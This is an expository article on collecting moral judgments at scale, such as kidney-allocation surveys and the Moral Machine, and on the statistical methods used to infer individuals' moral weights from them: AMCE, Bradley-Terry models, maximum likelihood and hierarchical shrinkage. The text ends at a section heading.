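# Collecting Moral Judgments at Scale and Inferring Individuals' Moral Principles

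## What it means to infer a moral principle from answers

Psychologists and computer scientists infer moral principles from answers by describing cases in which something morally serious is at stake, asking people what ought to happen in each, and fitting a model to one person's answers to work out which considerations influenced that person's judgments. The cases are usually hypothetical, such as a runaway train, a car whose brakes have failed, or two patients who need the same organ. Researchers have used the results to study political disagreement, to tell respondents about themselves, and to set priorities for software that has to rank people.

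### One kidney, two patients

Kidney allocation is a convenient example because the question is short and clearly important. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of hypothetical patients and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. They described each patient with eight facts, including years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Suppose we keep only two of these facts, the number of children who depend on the patient and the years of life the transplant would add, and a respondent called Maria answers three questions.

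In the first, patient A has two children, patient B has none, and both would gain ten years. Maria picks A. In the second, A has one child and would gain ten years, while B has no children and would gain fifteen. She picks A again. In the third, A has one child and would gain five years, while B has no children and would gain twenty. This time she picks B.

In Maria's answers, one child outweighs five extra years of life but not fifteen. If each year is worth one point, a child must be worth more than five points and fewer than fifteen. An analyst can assign one point per year and ten per child, then use those values to predict her answers to new questions. Real studies have more facts per patient, more questions, and respondents who contradict themselves, so they need statistics rather than simple arithmetic.

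Each of Maria's answers is a moral judgment, meaning a person's answer to a question about what is right, wrong or preferable in a described case. This excludes answers to "would you do it?" *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, reports that people answer that question systematically differently from "is it acceptable?" They were more sensitive to moral norms when they judged an act, and leaned more towards doing nothing when they said what they themselves would do.

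The number of children is a feature, a described property of a case that may affect the judgment. The ten points are a weight, a number that measures how strongly a feature affects one person's answers in a fitted model. A moral profile is the full set of weights, scores or rules inferred for one person, so Maria's profile so far has two weights.

Her questions were pairwise comparisons, which show two options and ask which should be chosen. They were also forced choices, because she had no button for "equal", "undecided" or "neither". If she had found the second case impossible and picked the same answer at random, the analyst would have drawn the same conclusion about children. In *New Version of the Moral Sense Test, Especially Designed for Philosophers* (2008), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel invited readers to try a web test of moral dilemmas, and one complained that it offered no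 way to indicate what they really thought.

An analyst can only find weights for features that were included in the questions. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) first asked 100 people which attributes an allocation policy should consider. Eighty named age, but only 18 named dependents. The team kept the three most popular categories, which all concerned age or health, so respondents in the next stage had no way to show how much weight they gave to dependents.

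A population average may not match any individual's profile. Freedman and colleagues had 289 people compare every pair among eight types of patient, 28 pairs each, and pooled all 8,092 answers into one set of scores. Participants chose a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank in 56.1 percent of the comparisons that included this type. That percentage doesn't show whether most people were lukewarm about this patient or whether the sample contained two camps who disagreed sharply. If half of a sample always puts parents first and the other half ignores whether patients have children, the pooled weight for having children falls between the two and doesn't describe anyone in the sample.

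Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, treat each person's weights as scattered around a "group norm" and infer the norm and the individual weights together. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) instead fits 24 weights to each of 137 countries and treats each country as a single voter. That may be useful for comparing policies, but a country's weights are an average and should not be read as any citizen's profile.

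### Three meanings of "principle"

Suppose the analyst says that Maria holds the principle that parents come first, within limits. This could mean that she would endorse such a rule if asked, that a weight on children predicts her answers, or that her mind does something like adding up points for children when she looks at two patients.

Researchers use the word "principle" for all of these, and they don't always say which they mean. Kim and colleagues define moral principles as the fitted weights. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, call a factor a principle if varying it consistently changes people's judgments, and they state that this assumes nothing about the psychological mechanism. Other researchers study the mechanism itself. *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences* fits one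 number for how much a person cares about the worst-off individual relative to the group, and another for how much harm that person finds acceptable to impose on one individual, to learn what computations go into the choice.

Predicting a person's answers accurately does not show how they reached them. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty people about kidney allocation, who described several quite different methods. One participant considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, because the suffering of even one child who might lose a parent seemed enormous. Another compared years of life first and considered dependents only if the years were close. Some gave patients points. Three versions of Maria, each using a method like these, would answer the original three questions and two new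 ones as shown below. The first gives ten points per child and one per year. The second gives ten points for having any children and one per year. The third decides by years unless the gap is under ten, in which case she decides by children.

| Patient A | Patient B | Points per child | Any children | Years first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 children, 10 years | 0 children, 10 years | A | A | A |
| 1 child, 10 years | 0 children, 15 years | A | A | A |
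| 1 child, 5 years | 0 children, 20 years | B | B | B |
| 3 children, 10 years | 1 child, 12 years | A | B | A |
| 3 children, 5 years | 0 children, 20 years | A | B | B |

The three are indistinguishable on the first three questions, and the weight of ten predicts all of them perfectly. Only the last two questions distinguish them. Better questions therefore help, but only up to a point, and Hoffman (1960), a psychologist at the Oregon Research Institute, explained why in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*. Hoffman fitted weighted sums to individual judges who rated strangers' intelligence or sociability from sets of scores, and argued that even perfect prediction would not show that anyone had "discovered" the mental process, since two different formulas can give identical outputs. The term "paramorphic" comes from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have different crystal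 structures but the same chemical formula, so the formula describes both correctly without distinguishing them.

What people endorse can also differ from what predicts their answers. Maria might say, if asked, that having children should not count, because counting it is unfair to people who have none. Several interviewees felt this kind of conflict. One had dismissed patients' future working hours as irrelevant but then had trouble setting them aside in an actual comparison, "even though I said that shouldn't matter".

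Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, found that 89 percent of respondents thought it permissible to turn a runaway train onto a side track, killing one person and saving five, while 11 percent thought it permissible to shove a man in front of the train for the same result. The researchers then asked people who judged only the first act permissible to explain why. They excluded blank answers and answers that invented extra facts, and accepted any real difference between the two cases as a sufficient explanation. Of the remaining 330 people, 70 percent still failed to give one.

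Cushman and colleagues tightened the comparison by using pairs of cases that differed in a single factor. People judged harm by action worse than harm by omission, and 81 percent of their explanations could account for the difference. They also judged harm worse when it was the means to a goal than when it was a foreseen side effect, but only 32 percent of their explanations could account for that difference. People could usually identify physical contact as what had influenced their judgments (60 percent of explanations were sufficient), but in 13 percent of explanations they denied that it made any moral difference. A principle about physical contact predicted those respondents' judgments even though they rejected it.

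These results describe averages, though, and it would be a mistake to apply them directly to individuals. In the pair of cases that Hauser and colleagues built to separate means from side effects, 56 percent of one group found the first permissible and 72 percent of another group found the second permissible. Of the people who saw both cases in one session, only 5.8 percent judged them differently. The researchers suspect that seeing two such similar stories in a row pushed people to answer alike. Even if they are right, a factor can clearly shift a population's average while having little visible effect on most members' own answers.

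Hoffman checked individuals by asking judges to divide 100 points among the sources of information according to how much each had mattered to them. He compares results for two judges of intelligence. One reported weights close to those fitted to the judge's ratings. The other's reported weights were further from the fitted ones, even though a weighted sum reproduced that judge's ratings almost perfectly. In a third case, a counselling psychologist described an elaborate way of reading patterns in the scores, but a model built to that description predicted the psychologist's judgments slightly worse than plain addition did. A handful of people rating personality is weak evidence about morals, but it does show that asking people for their weights and fitting their weights are separate measurements.

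### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A respondent who always clicks the patient on the left will give identical answers if she sees the same screens twice, but her answers will contain no information about who she thinks should get a kidney. When Keswani and colleagues repeated a case in their survey, they shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features. People changed their answers about 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the case.

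Unreliable answers limit how well any model can predict them. The weighted sum for one of Hoffman's judges correlated at 0.83 with the judge's ratings, nearly as high as the 0.84 correlation between the judge's first and second rounds of ratings.

Validity is harder to assess because it depends on which kind of principle the researcher wants to find. To test prediction, the analyst can hold back some of Maria's answers and check whether the weights predict them. To find the rule she endorses, somebody has to ask her. A claim about her mental process needs evidence beyond the choices, such as how long she took or how she reasoned aloud about the case. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) warns that people may base their choices on personal desires and prejudices rather than on values such as equality or justice. Some of the kidney interviewees thought that being parents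 had biased them towards patients with dependents, and hoped a computer might be more objective. For someone like that, a large and perfectly stable weight on children would accurately predict the next answer but misrepresent what the person thinks is right.

### From questionnaires to choice platforms

The older tradition in moral psychology, which includes Lawrence Kohlberg's work on children's moral development, studied the reasons people gave for their judgments. Kohlberg placed people in stages according to those reasons, and largely assumed that the principles they stated were the ones that produced their judgments. The Moral Sense Test, a Harvard website, let researchers test that assumption on a large scale. Hauser and colleagues used responses from about 5,000 visitors from 120 countries who took the test between September 2003 and January 2004.

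YourMorals.org followed in 2008 with a wider set of quizzes, many of which asked people to directly rate values such as fairness or respect for authority. More than 150,000 people had completed its surveys when UC Irvine, where part of the team worked, published an account of the site.

Platforms built around choices came next. The best known is the Moral Machine, which asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used over 18 million pairwise comparisons from 1.3 million of its respondents. By then computer scientists had methods for preference learning, which estimates what people want from what they choose, and cognitive scientists were applying similar ideas to morality. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) described a moral theory as a weighted set of principles and modelled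 how a child might infer one from a few noisy examples of adult behaviour. Kim and colleagues applied that framework to the Moral Machine answers.

What a profile needs to provide depends on its purpose. The founders of YourMorals.org wanted to understand disagreement. They thought American partisans fought so bitterly partly because neither side understood the other's honest moral intentions. Their site also offers self-knowledge, since visitors immediately see how their scores compare with other people's. Self-knowledge can be uncomfortable even without a score. One of Schwitzgebel's respondents, who had a doctorate in philosophy and taught students to reason from principles, came away thinking their own answers were "completely contradictory".

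The most consequential use of inferred principles is to guide automated decisions. Freedman and colleagues put their pooled weights into a simulated kidney exchange, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors with one another. The software first found the largest possible number of transplants and used the weights only to break ties, but it still matched patients of the most favoured type nearly twice as often as those of the least favoured. When the team replaced the fitted weights with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the matches hardly changed, which suggests that the order of the weights mattered here, not their exact values. The team advised against using the weights in a real exchange, which in their view would need more detailed attributes and input from patients, donors and surgeons.

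## Collecting millions of answers: the Moral Machine and its method

The Moral Machine collected almost five thousand times as many answers as Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey, because its builders had software write the questions and made answering them feel like a game. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories, who answered in ten languages. The site stayed open afterwards and collected over 100 million decisions in total, according to *Moral Machine (2018-2020)*, a project page on Rahwan.me by one of its creators.

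### How the software composes a dilemma

In every question, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and it will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. The visitor sees a picture of each outcome under the question "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicks on one. Each group has one to five characters from a set of twenty that includes a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, male and female doctors, a dog and a cat.

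A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them test six features of the characters (species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status), with two dilemmas for each feature. The thirteenth is completely random. To compose a gender dilemma, the software picks a group size, draws that many female characters and puts their male counterparts on the other side. For example, one side might have a girl and a female doctor, and the other a boy and a male doctor. For a dilemma about numbers, the software builds two identical groups and adds characters to one.

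The software then randomly sets three more features, for a total of nine: which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car or both are on foot, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, illegally or without any signal. These three features create 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 versions of every dilemma, or about 26 million dilemmas in total. Analysts can separate the features' effects because the software sets them at random. If the old always died when the car stayed on course, an analyst couldn't tell a preference for saving the young from a preference for leaving the car alone.

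Setting aside two dilemmas for each feature mattered because the possible dilemmas are unevenly divided among the features. There are so many ways to add extra characters that 82 percent of the possible dilemmas are about numbers, and only about one in 1,800 is about gender. If the software had picked dilemmas at random from the whole list, each with an equal chance, most visitors would never have seen one about gender.

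The builders also limited the scenarios. Passengers can't jaywalk, so only pedestrians have a legal status, and passengers never face other passengers because that would take a second car. Every death is certain, and it is always known who is a doctor and who is a criminal. Visitors also can't choose to have the car slow down and stop safely. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) explains that the builders left out this option so that nobody could escape the dilemma by choosing a completely satisfying answer.

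### A survey that people want to take

Awad and Dsouza recall in *Inside the Moral Machine* that the team modelled the survey on personality quizzes and designed it to encourage sharing, so that respondents would recruit others. It went online on 23 June 2016 as a companion to a journal article about self-driving cars and crashed half an hour later. That October it reached the front page of Reddit twice. YouTubers with huge audiences also filmed themselves playing it.

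After the thirteenth dilemma, visitors see which character they spared most, which they sacrificed most, and how much each of the nine features mattered in their choices compared with other people's. They can post the results to their social networks, which advertises the site. The results reward respondents at almost no cost to the researchers, but they are a very crude moral profile. After one session, the result for gender is based on only two gender dilemmas, plus the random dilemma if it happened to involve gender.

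This format gave the researchers less control over who took part and how. Their volunteers were disproportionately young, male and college-educated. Visitors could leave halfway through a session or play twenty sessions, and somebody who disliked their summary could play again and answer differently. The YouTubers were performing for an audience, and Awad and Dsouza noticed them repeatedly making up rules that the next dilemma undermined.

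Awad and colleagues checked how much this affected the averages. They re-ran the analysis using only each person's first completed session, before they had seen a summary, and the effects kept their direction and rough size. The same was true when they compared dilemmas from different points in a session, options on the left and right of the screen, and phones with desktop computers. Visitors who had opened the written description of a scene showed larger effects than those who relied on the pictures, so the published effects may be slightly too small. These checks are reassuring about the population's averages, but they can't show whether a particular visitor was serious.

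### The average marginal component effect

The team analysed the clicks with conjoint analysis, a family of survey methods that show people options differing in several features at once and estimate the effect of each feature from their choices. The standard measure is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability of choosing an option when one feature changes, with the other features held fixed and then averaged over their joint distribution. In the Moral Machine, the AMCE for age is

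AMCE = Σ π(a) × [P(spare the group if young, given a) − P(spare the group if old, given a)]

where *a* is one combination of the other features, π(a) is how often that combination occurs, and the sum runs over all combinations.

Suppose the only other feature is whether the crossing has signals. Respondents spare the young over the old 80% to 20% when there are no signals, a difference of 0.6, and 70% to 30% when there are, a difference of 0.4. If half the dilemmas have signals, the AMCE is 0.5. If nine in ten have them, it is 0.42, even though respondents' preferences are the same. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai discuss this dependence on how often the other features occur. The Moral Machine showed crossings without signals more often than crossings with them, so the team reweighted the answers to give each legal status equal influence.

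The AMCE also depends on which groups the designers paired. In the main data, young characters always faced older ones and women always faced men. The team later added a few dilemmas between similar groups but left them out of the main results. They calculated that giving such dilemmas an equal share would have halved five of the six character effects, all except the one for numbers. The published effects therefore apply to choices between contrasting groups and are not directly comparable with AMCEs from a survey that pairs its options at random.

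### What the visitors spared

The three strongest effects favoured humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. In dilemmas that set the young against the old, the AMCE was 0.49, which means that respondents spared the young roughly three-quarters of the time. Respondents also favoured, in decreasing order of strength, pedestrians who crossed legally over those who didn't, higher social status over lower, the fit over the large, women over men, and pedestrians over passengers. The weakest preference was for leaving the car on course, with an AMCE of 0.06, or about 53 choices in every 100.

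The team also compared single characters with an ordinary adult, using only the completely random dilemmas. A girl was 15 percentage points more likely than an adult to survive, and a cat was 16 points less likely. The baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman were the most likely to survive, while the criminal was less likely to survive than the dog.

With this much data, chance error almost disappears, and the standard error for the age effect is only 0.0008. An unrepresentative sample or an odd question can still bias the estimate, and having more people play doesn't reduce that bias.

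Almost 493,000 people also filled in an optional survey about themselves. Age, gender, education, income, politics and religion all made little difference, and no group the team compared reversed any of the nine preferences on average. Men also favoured sparing women, but less strongly than women did.

For the comparison between countries, Awad and colleagues kept the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, computed nine AMCEs for each and grouped countries with similar results. They found three clusters:

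| Cluster | Main members | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and many European countries | Stronger preference for humans over pets than in the Southern cluster |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and others | Weaker preference for the young and for higher status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some places with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, higher status, women and the fit; weaker for humans over pets |

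The preferences for pedestrians and for people who cross legally each had about the same strength in all three clusters. Before grouping the countries, the team rescaled each effect by how much it varied between countries, so a small difference on a feature where countries mostly agree could count as much as a large difference on a feature where they differ more. Most countries agreed on the direction of the preferences but differed in their strength.

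Some evidence suggests that these differences reflect more than who happened to visit the site. Respondents in countries culturally further from the United States, as measured by an established international values survey, tended to give answers further from the American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. Respondents in countries with more economic inequality tended to show a stronger preference for saving people of high status, with a correlation of 0.41.

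### An average is not a majority

In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving ruled out distinguishing between potential victims by age. Awad and colleagues noted that this rule conflicts with the strong preference for sparing the young, and warned policymakers to expect a backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices children. Anyone weighing that warning would want to know how many people hold the preference, which an AMCE doesn't measure.

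In a hypothetical population, 40 percent of people always spare the young. The other 60 percent prefer to spare the old, but other features outweigh that preference fairly often, so they spare the old in 65 percent of cases.

| Share of people | How often they spare the young | How often they spare the old | Shift towards the young |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 0% | +1.0 |
| 60% | 35% | 65% | −0.3 |
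| Everyone | 61% | 39% | +0.22 |

The AMCE is 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × (−0.3) = +0.22. Most answers favour the young, and most people favour the old.

Some researchers report marginal means instead. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment on AI regulation, does so in its main text. A marginal mean is the average probability that people choose an option with a given feature, which here is 61 percent for the young. It is easier to read than an AMCE, but it doesn't reveal the 60 percent majority either.

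*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (2022) started a debate about this among political scientists, who often use conjoint surveys to study which candidates people vote for. In it, Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik complained that their colleagues frequently read the results as majority preferences, and showed that an AMCE can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference even when every respondent is rational.

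Defenders of the AMCE accept the arithmetic but reply that real candidates differ in many ways at once, so it matters how strongly voters care about a feature as well as which version they prefer. Most voters might slightly prefer a right-handed candidate, all else being equal, but never let that decide their vote. A headcount would then make handedness look very important, while its AMCE would be close to zero. The defenders also prove that, in a survey that matches the election in question, the AMCE equals a feature's average effect on a candidate's expected vote share, which is what most election researchers want to know. They agree that the AMCE doesn't measure the share of people who prefer the feature or the change in a candidate's chance of winning.

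This is a good defence for elections, but it is weaker for car crashes, because nobody will vote on each crash and so there is no vote share for the AMCE to predict. The AMCE also captures the strength of a preference only in the sense of how consistently a feature decides someone's choices against whatever else is on the screen. A visitor who mechanically clicks on the children therefore counts as having the strongest possible preference, while one who agonises over every case may count as having a weak one.

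Abramson and colleagues derive bounds on the share of people who prefer a feature, and a rough version can be applied to the Moral Machine results. No one's shift can exceed +1, so if everyone counts equally, an average of 0.49 towards sparing the young requires more than 49 percent of people to lean that way. A majority could still favour the old, but only if nearly everyone who leaned towards the young spared them every time and nearly everyone else was almost indifferent. That is very unlikely in a population this varied, so most visitors probably did favour the young. The average effect for leaving the car on course is 0.06, which guarantees only that more than 6 percent of people lean that way, so it would be unwise to draw any conclusion about the majority.

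Counting the people in each group directly would require estimating each person's own shift, but one session contains only two dilemmas designed to test age. Somebody from the 60 percent in the table would spare the young in both about one time in eight, and the analyst would then put that person in the wrong group.

### Forum verdicts and multi-country experiments

Researchers can also collect judgments that people have already made for their own reasons. The best-known source is "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters answer with a standard verdict and usually a reason. They can blame the writer, the other person, everyone or no one, or ask for more information, so unlike Moral Machine users, they don't have to pick a side. The quarrels are about things like weddings, housemates and money, which are much closer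 to the moral problems most people face than runaway cars are.

Nobody designed the questions, which causes problems. Each story comes from only one party to the quarrel. Commenters choose which stories to judge, and they can read other people's verdicts first. The features of a case are also hard to separate, because a writer who broke a promise may also have lied about it. Before fitting any model, somebody has to read the text and decide what the features are, and two analysts may decide differently.

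Multi-country experiments have the opposite strengths. Researchers write the cases and give everyone the same ones, which makes the answers easy to compare. The Moral Machine team published one with 70,000 participants in 42 countries, an average of roughly 1,700 per country, which is listed in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*. But experiments like this tend to collect few answers from each participant. The Moral Machine site's "Classic" mode has three traditional trolley dilemmas, and three two-way choices can divide people into only eight groups. Even *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, with 14,239 respondents, asked each to compare only nine pairs of proposals.

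For modelling individuals, the Moral Machine is narrowly the best of the three. It collected about 17 decisions per visitor on average, and the software recorded every feature of every dilemma. That is still too few decisions to estimate nine weights reliably from one person's answers alone, so Kim and colleagues estimated individual weights together with a group norm. A devoted Reddit commenter may judge hundreds of stories, but hardly anyone else in the sample has judged the same ones. Experiments are limited mostly by budget and patience. Freedman and colleagues got 28 answers per person about patients who differed in only three ways, which gives far more information per weight than a Moral Machine session.

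## Estimating one person's weights from a few choices

Almost everyone makes some inconsistent choices, so researchers use random utility models, in which each option has a score and people usually, but not always, choose the option with the higher score. The model is simple, but estimating about twenty weights for someone who has answered only thirteen questions is hard.

### From weights to probabilities

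To score an option, the analyst multiplies each of its features by the person's weight for that feature and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Suppose Maria, who chose between kidney patients earlier, now plays the Moral Machine. Her weights are 0.8 for each life saved and −1.0 for saving a group of jaywalkers. Option A saves four jaywalkers, and option B saves two people who are crossing legally. A scores 4 × 0.8 − 1.0 = 2.2 and B scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so A is ahead by 0.6. The standard formula turns this difference into a probability:

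P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

With a difference of 0.6, Maria picks A about 65 percent of the time. She would pick it half the time with no difference and 95 percent of the time with a difference of 3.

Only the difference between the two options counts, so anything they share cancels out. If each group includes one doctor, Maria's answer contains no information about how she values doctors.

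If both of Maria's weights doubled, her priorities would stay the same, and jaywalking would still cancel out one and a quarter lives. But she would follow those priorities more consistently, picking A 77 percent of the time. A large weight can mean that someone cares a lot about a feature or just that they answer with little randomness, so it is safer to compare one person's weights with each other than to compare raw weights between people.

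The analyst also has to decide how to count jaywalking. The example counts it once for the whole group, whereas Kim and colleagues' model of Moral Machine answers counts every pedestrian who crosses on red. With that rule and the same two weights, option A would lose four points instead of one, and Maria would pick it only 8 percent of the time.

The formula is a version of the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In its original form the model has no features. Each item has a positive strength, and

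P(A over B) = strength A / (strength A + strength B)

The two formulas are identical if the strength of an option is exp(score). Freedman and colleagues gave each of their eight types of kidney patient such a strength. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* warns against reading these numbers as moral values. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90 percent of the time, the young patient's strength is nine times as high, but saving the young patient isn't necessarily worth nine times as much. Adding features to the model lets it score combinations that nobody has judged.

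These methods assume that the randomness in people's answers is just noise. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, imagine someone choosing whether a trolley should spare their mother or a thousand strangers, and then whether it should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag. The person is torn in the first case and indifferent in the second, but a score-based model can represent both only as two options with similar scores. It also cannot represent thresholds or fixed rules.

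### Finding the weights that fit best

The analyst has to infer the weights from the person's answers, usually by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make those answers most probable. Suppose a respondent called Leo faces ten dilemmas in which one side has one more person than the other and nothing else differs, and he saves the larger group eight times. If his weight per life were 0.5, the probability of his exact sequence of answers would be 0.0032, and if it were 3, the probability would be 0.0015. The best value is 1.39, which gives a probability of 0.0067. At that weight the model predicts that he saves the larger group 80 percent of the time, which matches his answers.

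If Leo had saved the larger group all ten times, no finite weight would fit his answers best, because the fit would keep improving as the weight grew. A weight of 3 would give his answers a probability of 62 percent, 5 would give 94 percent and 10 would give 99.95 percent. Ten consistent answers are good evidence that Leo cares about how many people are saved, but they aren't enough to estimate how much he cares.

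The same thing happens with several weights whenever some combination of them gets every answer right, which is easy with a short questionnaire. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, describe Thomas Cover's classic result about answers that are coin flips, unrelated to the features. When there are many weights and fewer than two answers per weight, some set of weights will almost certainly fit all the coin flips perfectly. Candès and Sur show that the method needs even more answers per weight when the features do influence the answers, because consistent people are easier to fit perfectly. A perfect fit to a dozen answers is therefore weak evidence that the analyst has found a real pattern.

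### Fourteen answers and 23 weights

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors. The visitors made 18,254,285 comparisons, about 14 per person, and each model had 23 weights: 20 for the different characters, one for whether the group was inside the car, one for legality, and one for the total number of characters.

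They used the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which is closely related to the formula above. It adds normally distributed noise to each option's score and assumes the person picks the option with the higher total. The resulting curve has almost the same shape as the Bradley-Terry curve, but the weights are on a smaller scale, so the two models' weights aren't directly comparable. The likelihood has a single peak, so a computer can find the best-fitting weights quickly, which is useful when there are 1.3 million people to fit.

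Unless some of the questions are redundant, some set of 23 weights will reproduce any 14 answers perfectly, even random clicks. Plain maximum likelihood then has no finite solution, because the likelihood keeps rising as those weights are scaled up. The numbers a program returns depend on when it stopped searching or on some added restriction. Also, no amount of data can determine all 23 weights, because the total number of characters is the sum of the twenty character counts. An analyst could add one to the total's weight, subtract one from every character's weight, and get exactly the same predictions.

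The team acknowledged that 14 answers may be too few for highly accurate individual models, and its simulations support this. The researchers invented voters with known weights, generated answers from them, and fitted the model to those answers. They then checked whether a vote among 20 fitted models chose the same winner from five options as a vote among the 20 true models.

| Features | 30 answers per voter | 100 answers per voter |
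|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 20 | 74.6% | 88.2% |

These figures probably overstate the accuracy of the individual models, because errors partly cancel when people vote together. With ten features and 30 answers per voter, accuracy rose from 84.3 to 89.3 percent when the number of voters increased from 20 to 40, although the team had learned no more about any one voter.

### Averaging the profiles

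Noothigattu and colleagues wanted a single model that could choose quickly in an emergency, so they averaged each weight across all the voters. They proved that, among models of this type, the one with the average weights comes closest to the voters' average score for every option. With a single set of weights, the decision is easy, because most standard voting rules would pick the option with the highest score.

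To test the shortcut, the team compared the averaged model's choices with the results of a vote among the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2 percent of 3,000 test cases with two options, and in 95.1 percent of cases with ten. This is good evidence that averaging loses little of the information in the individual models. Because the test treated those models as the standard, it can't show whether they were right about the people.

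Averaging also assumes that everyone's weights are on the same scale. Suppose two people have a weight of +0.5 for sparing the young and a third has −2.0. The average is −0.33, so the averaged weights favor sparing the old, perhaps only because the third person answered more consistently. Averaging also gives people a reason to exaggerate their preferences.

*A Voting-Based System* gives every voter equal weight, but that doesn't guarantee each group its share of the decisions. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) measures how often each group gets its way when groups disagree, using simplified populations in which everyone within a group agrees. Suppose 70 percent of people care only about one feature, 30 percent care equally strongly about another, and every possible trade-off between the two is equally common. The average weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and the minority wins about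 26 percent of the disputes. A minority of 10 percent would win only about 7 percent.

Poor individual models can still produce a useful average because a population is much easier to learn about than a person. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one comparison per person is enough to recover a population's average weights, though not how much people differ. With two comparisons per person, an analyst can recover the whole distribution of weights. The proofs assume that the analyst can ask about any trade-off and survey as many people as necessary, and they rescale everyone's weights to the same overall size.

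The second answer is so valuable because it shows whether a person's answers are correlated. Suppose everyone in one town picks A 60 percent of the time, while in another town 60 percent of people always pick A and the rest always pick B. If each person answers once, the two towns' results look the same. If each person answers the same question twice, 52 percent of people in the first town repeat their answer, while everyone in the second does.

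An analyst who knows the distribution still doesn't know where a particular person falls in it. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, work with a related model in which people prefer whichever option is closer to their personal ideal. They note that nobody can recover the individual ideals when each person makes far fewer comparisons than there are dimensions.

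### Borrowing from other people's answers

Kim and colleagues used the distribution to estimate individuals' weights. If an analyst knows only that Maria is Danish, the best guess about her weights is what is typical of Danes. As she answers questions, the analyst can move the guess towards what her answers suggest. A model that estimates individuals and their group together in this way is called a hierarchical model.

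Kim and colleagues first reduced the number of weights they had to estimate. They described each outcome with 24 counts, which covered the twenty characters and circumstances such as crossing on red, and then converted these into 18 features that were more abstract. An elderly woman, for example, counts towards both "old" and "female". A person's choice to save a female doctor therefore also helps estimate how they value other women and other doctors.

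The model then assumes that each person's weights come from a normal distribution around the group's:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_group, Σ_group)

Here wᵢ is the list of person *i*'s weights, w_group is the list of group averages, and Σ_group is a table of how weights vary within the group. Its diagonal contains the variance of each weight, which is large for features on which the group disagrees. The other entries are covariances, which show which weights tend to go together. Kim and colleagues expect a culture that highly values infants to highly value pregnancy too, so an answer about a baby should also shift the estimate for pregnant women.

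The software estimates the group's averages and variances along with everyone's individual weights. It uses Bayesian inference, which combines a starting guess, called a prior, with the probability of the observed answers. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used the same method in their model of how children learn morality. In one illustration, Kim and colleagues fitted the model to 13 answers from each of 99 Danish respondents and obtained a group norm and a profile for each respondent.

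The effect on an individual estimate is called shrinkage, and a single weight is enough to show it. Suppose the group's average weight on saving the young is 1.0, with a variance of 0.25. Maria's own answers suggest a weight of 3.0, but she has given only a few, so that estimate has a variance of 1.0. The combined estimate is an average in which each number counts in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

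(1.0/0.25 + 3.0/1.0) / (1/0.25 + 1/1.0) = (4 + 3) / (4 + 1) = 1.4

The group's average counts four times as much as Maria's own answers, so her estimate is much closer to 1.0 than to 3.0. The exact calculation for either-or answers is more complicated but works the same way.

The adjustment also changes Maria's other estimated weights when they covary with the first. If weights on the young and on pregnant women have the same average and variance in this group, and a correlation of 0.8, then raising Maria's estimated weight on the young by 0.4 raises her estimated weight on pregnant women by 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. That estimate becomes 1.32, even though she hasn't yet seen a dilemma involving a pregnant woman.

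Borrowing is also a natural way to handle someone like Leo, whose perfectly consistent answers pushed his weight towards infinity. A common, simpler fix is to penalise large weights, which has the same effect as a prior centred on zero. This assumes that Leo doesn't care about a feature until his answers provide evidence that he does. A hierarchical model assumes that he cares about it roughly as much as other people do, which is usually a better guess.

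### Does borrowing improve the predictions?
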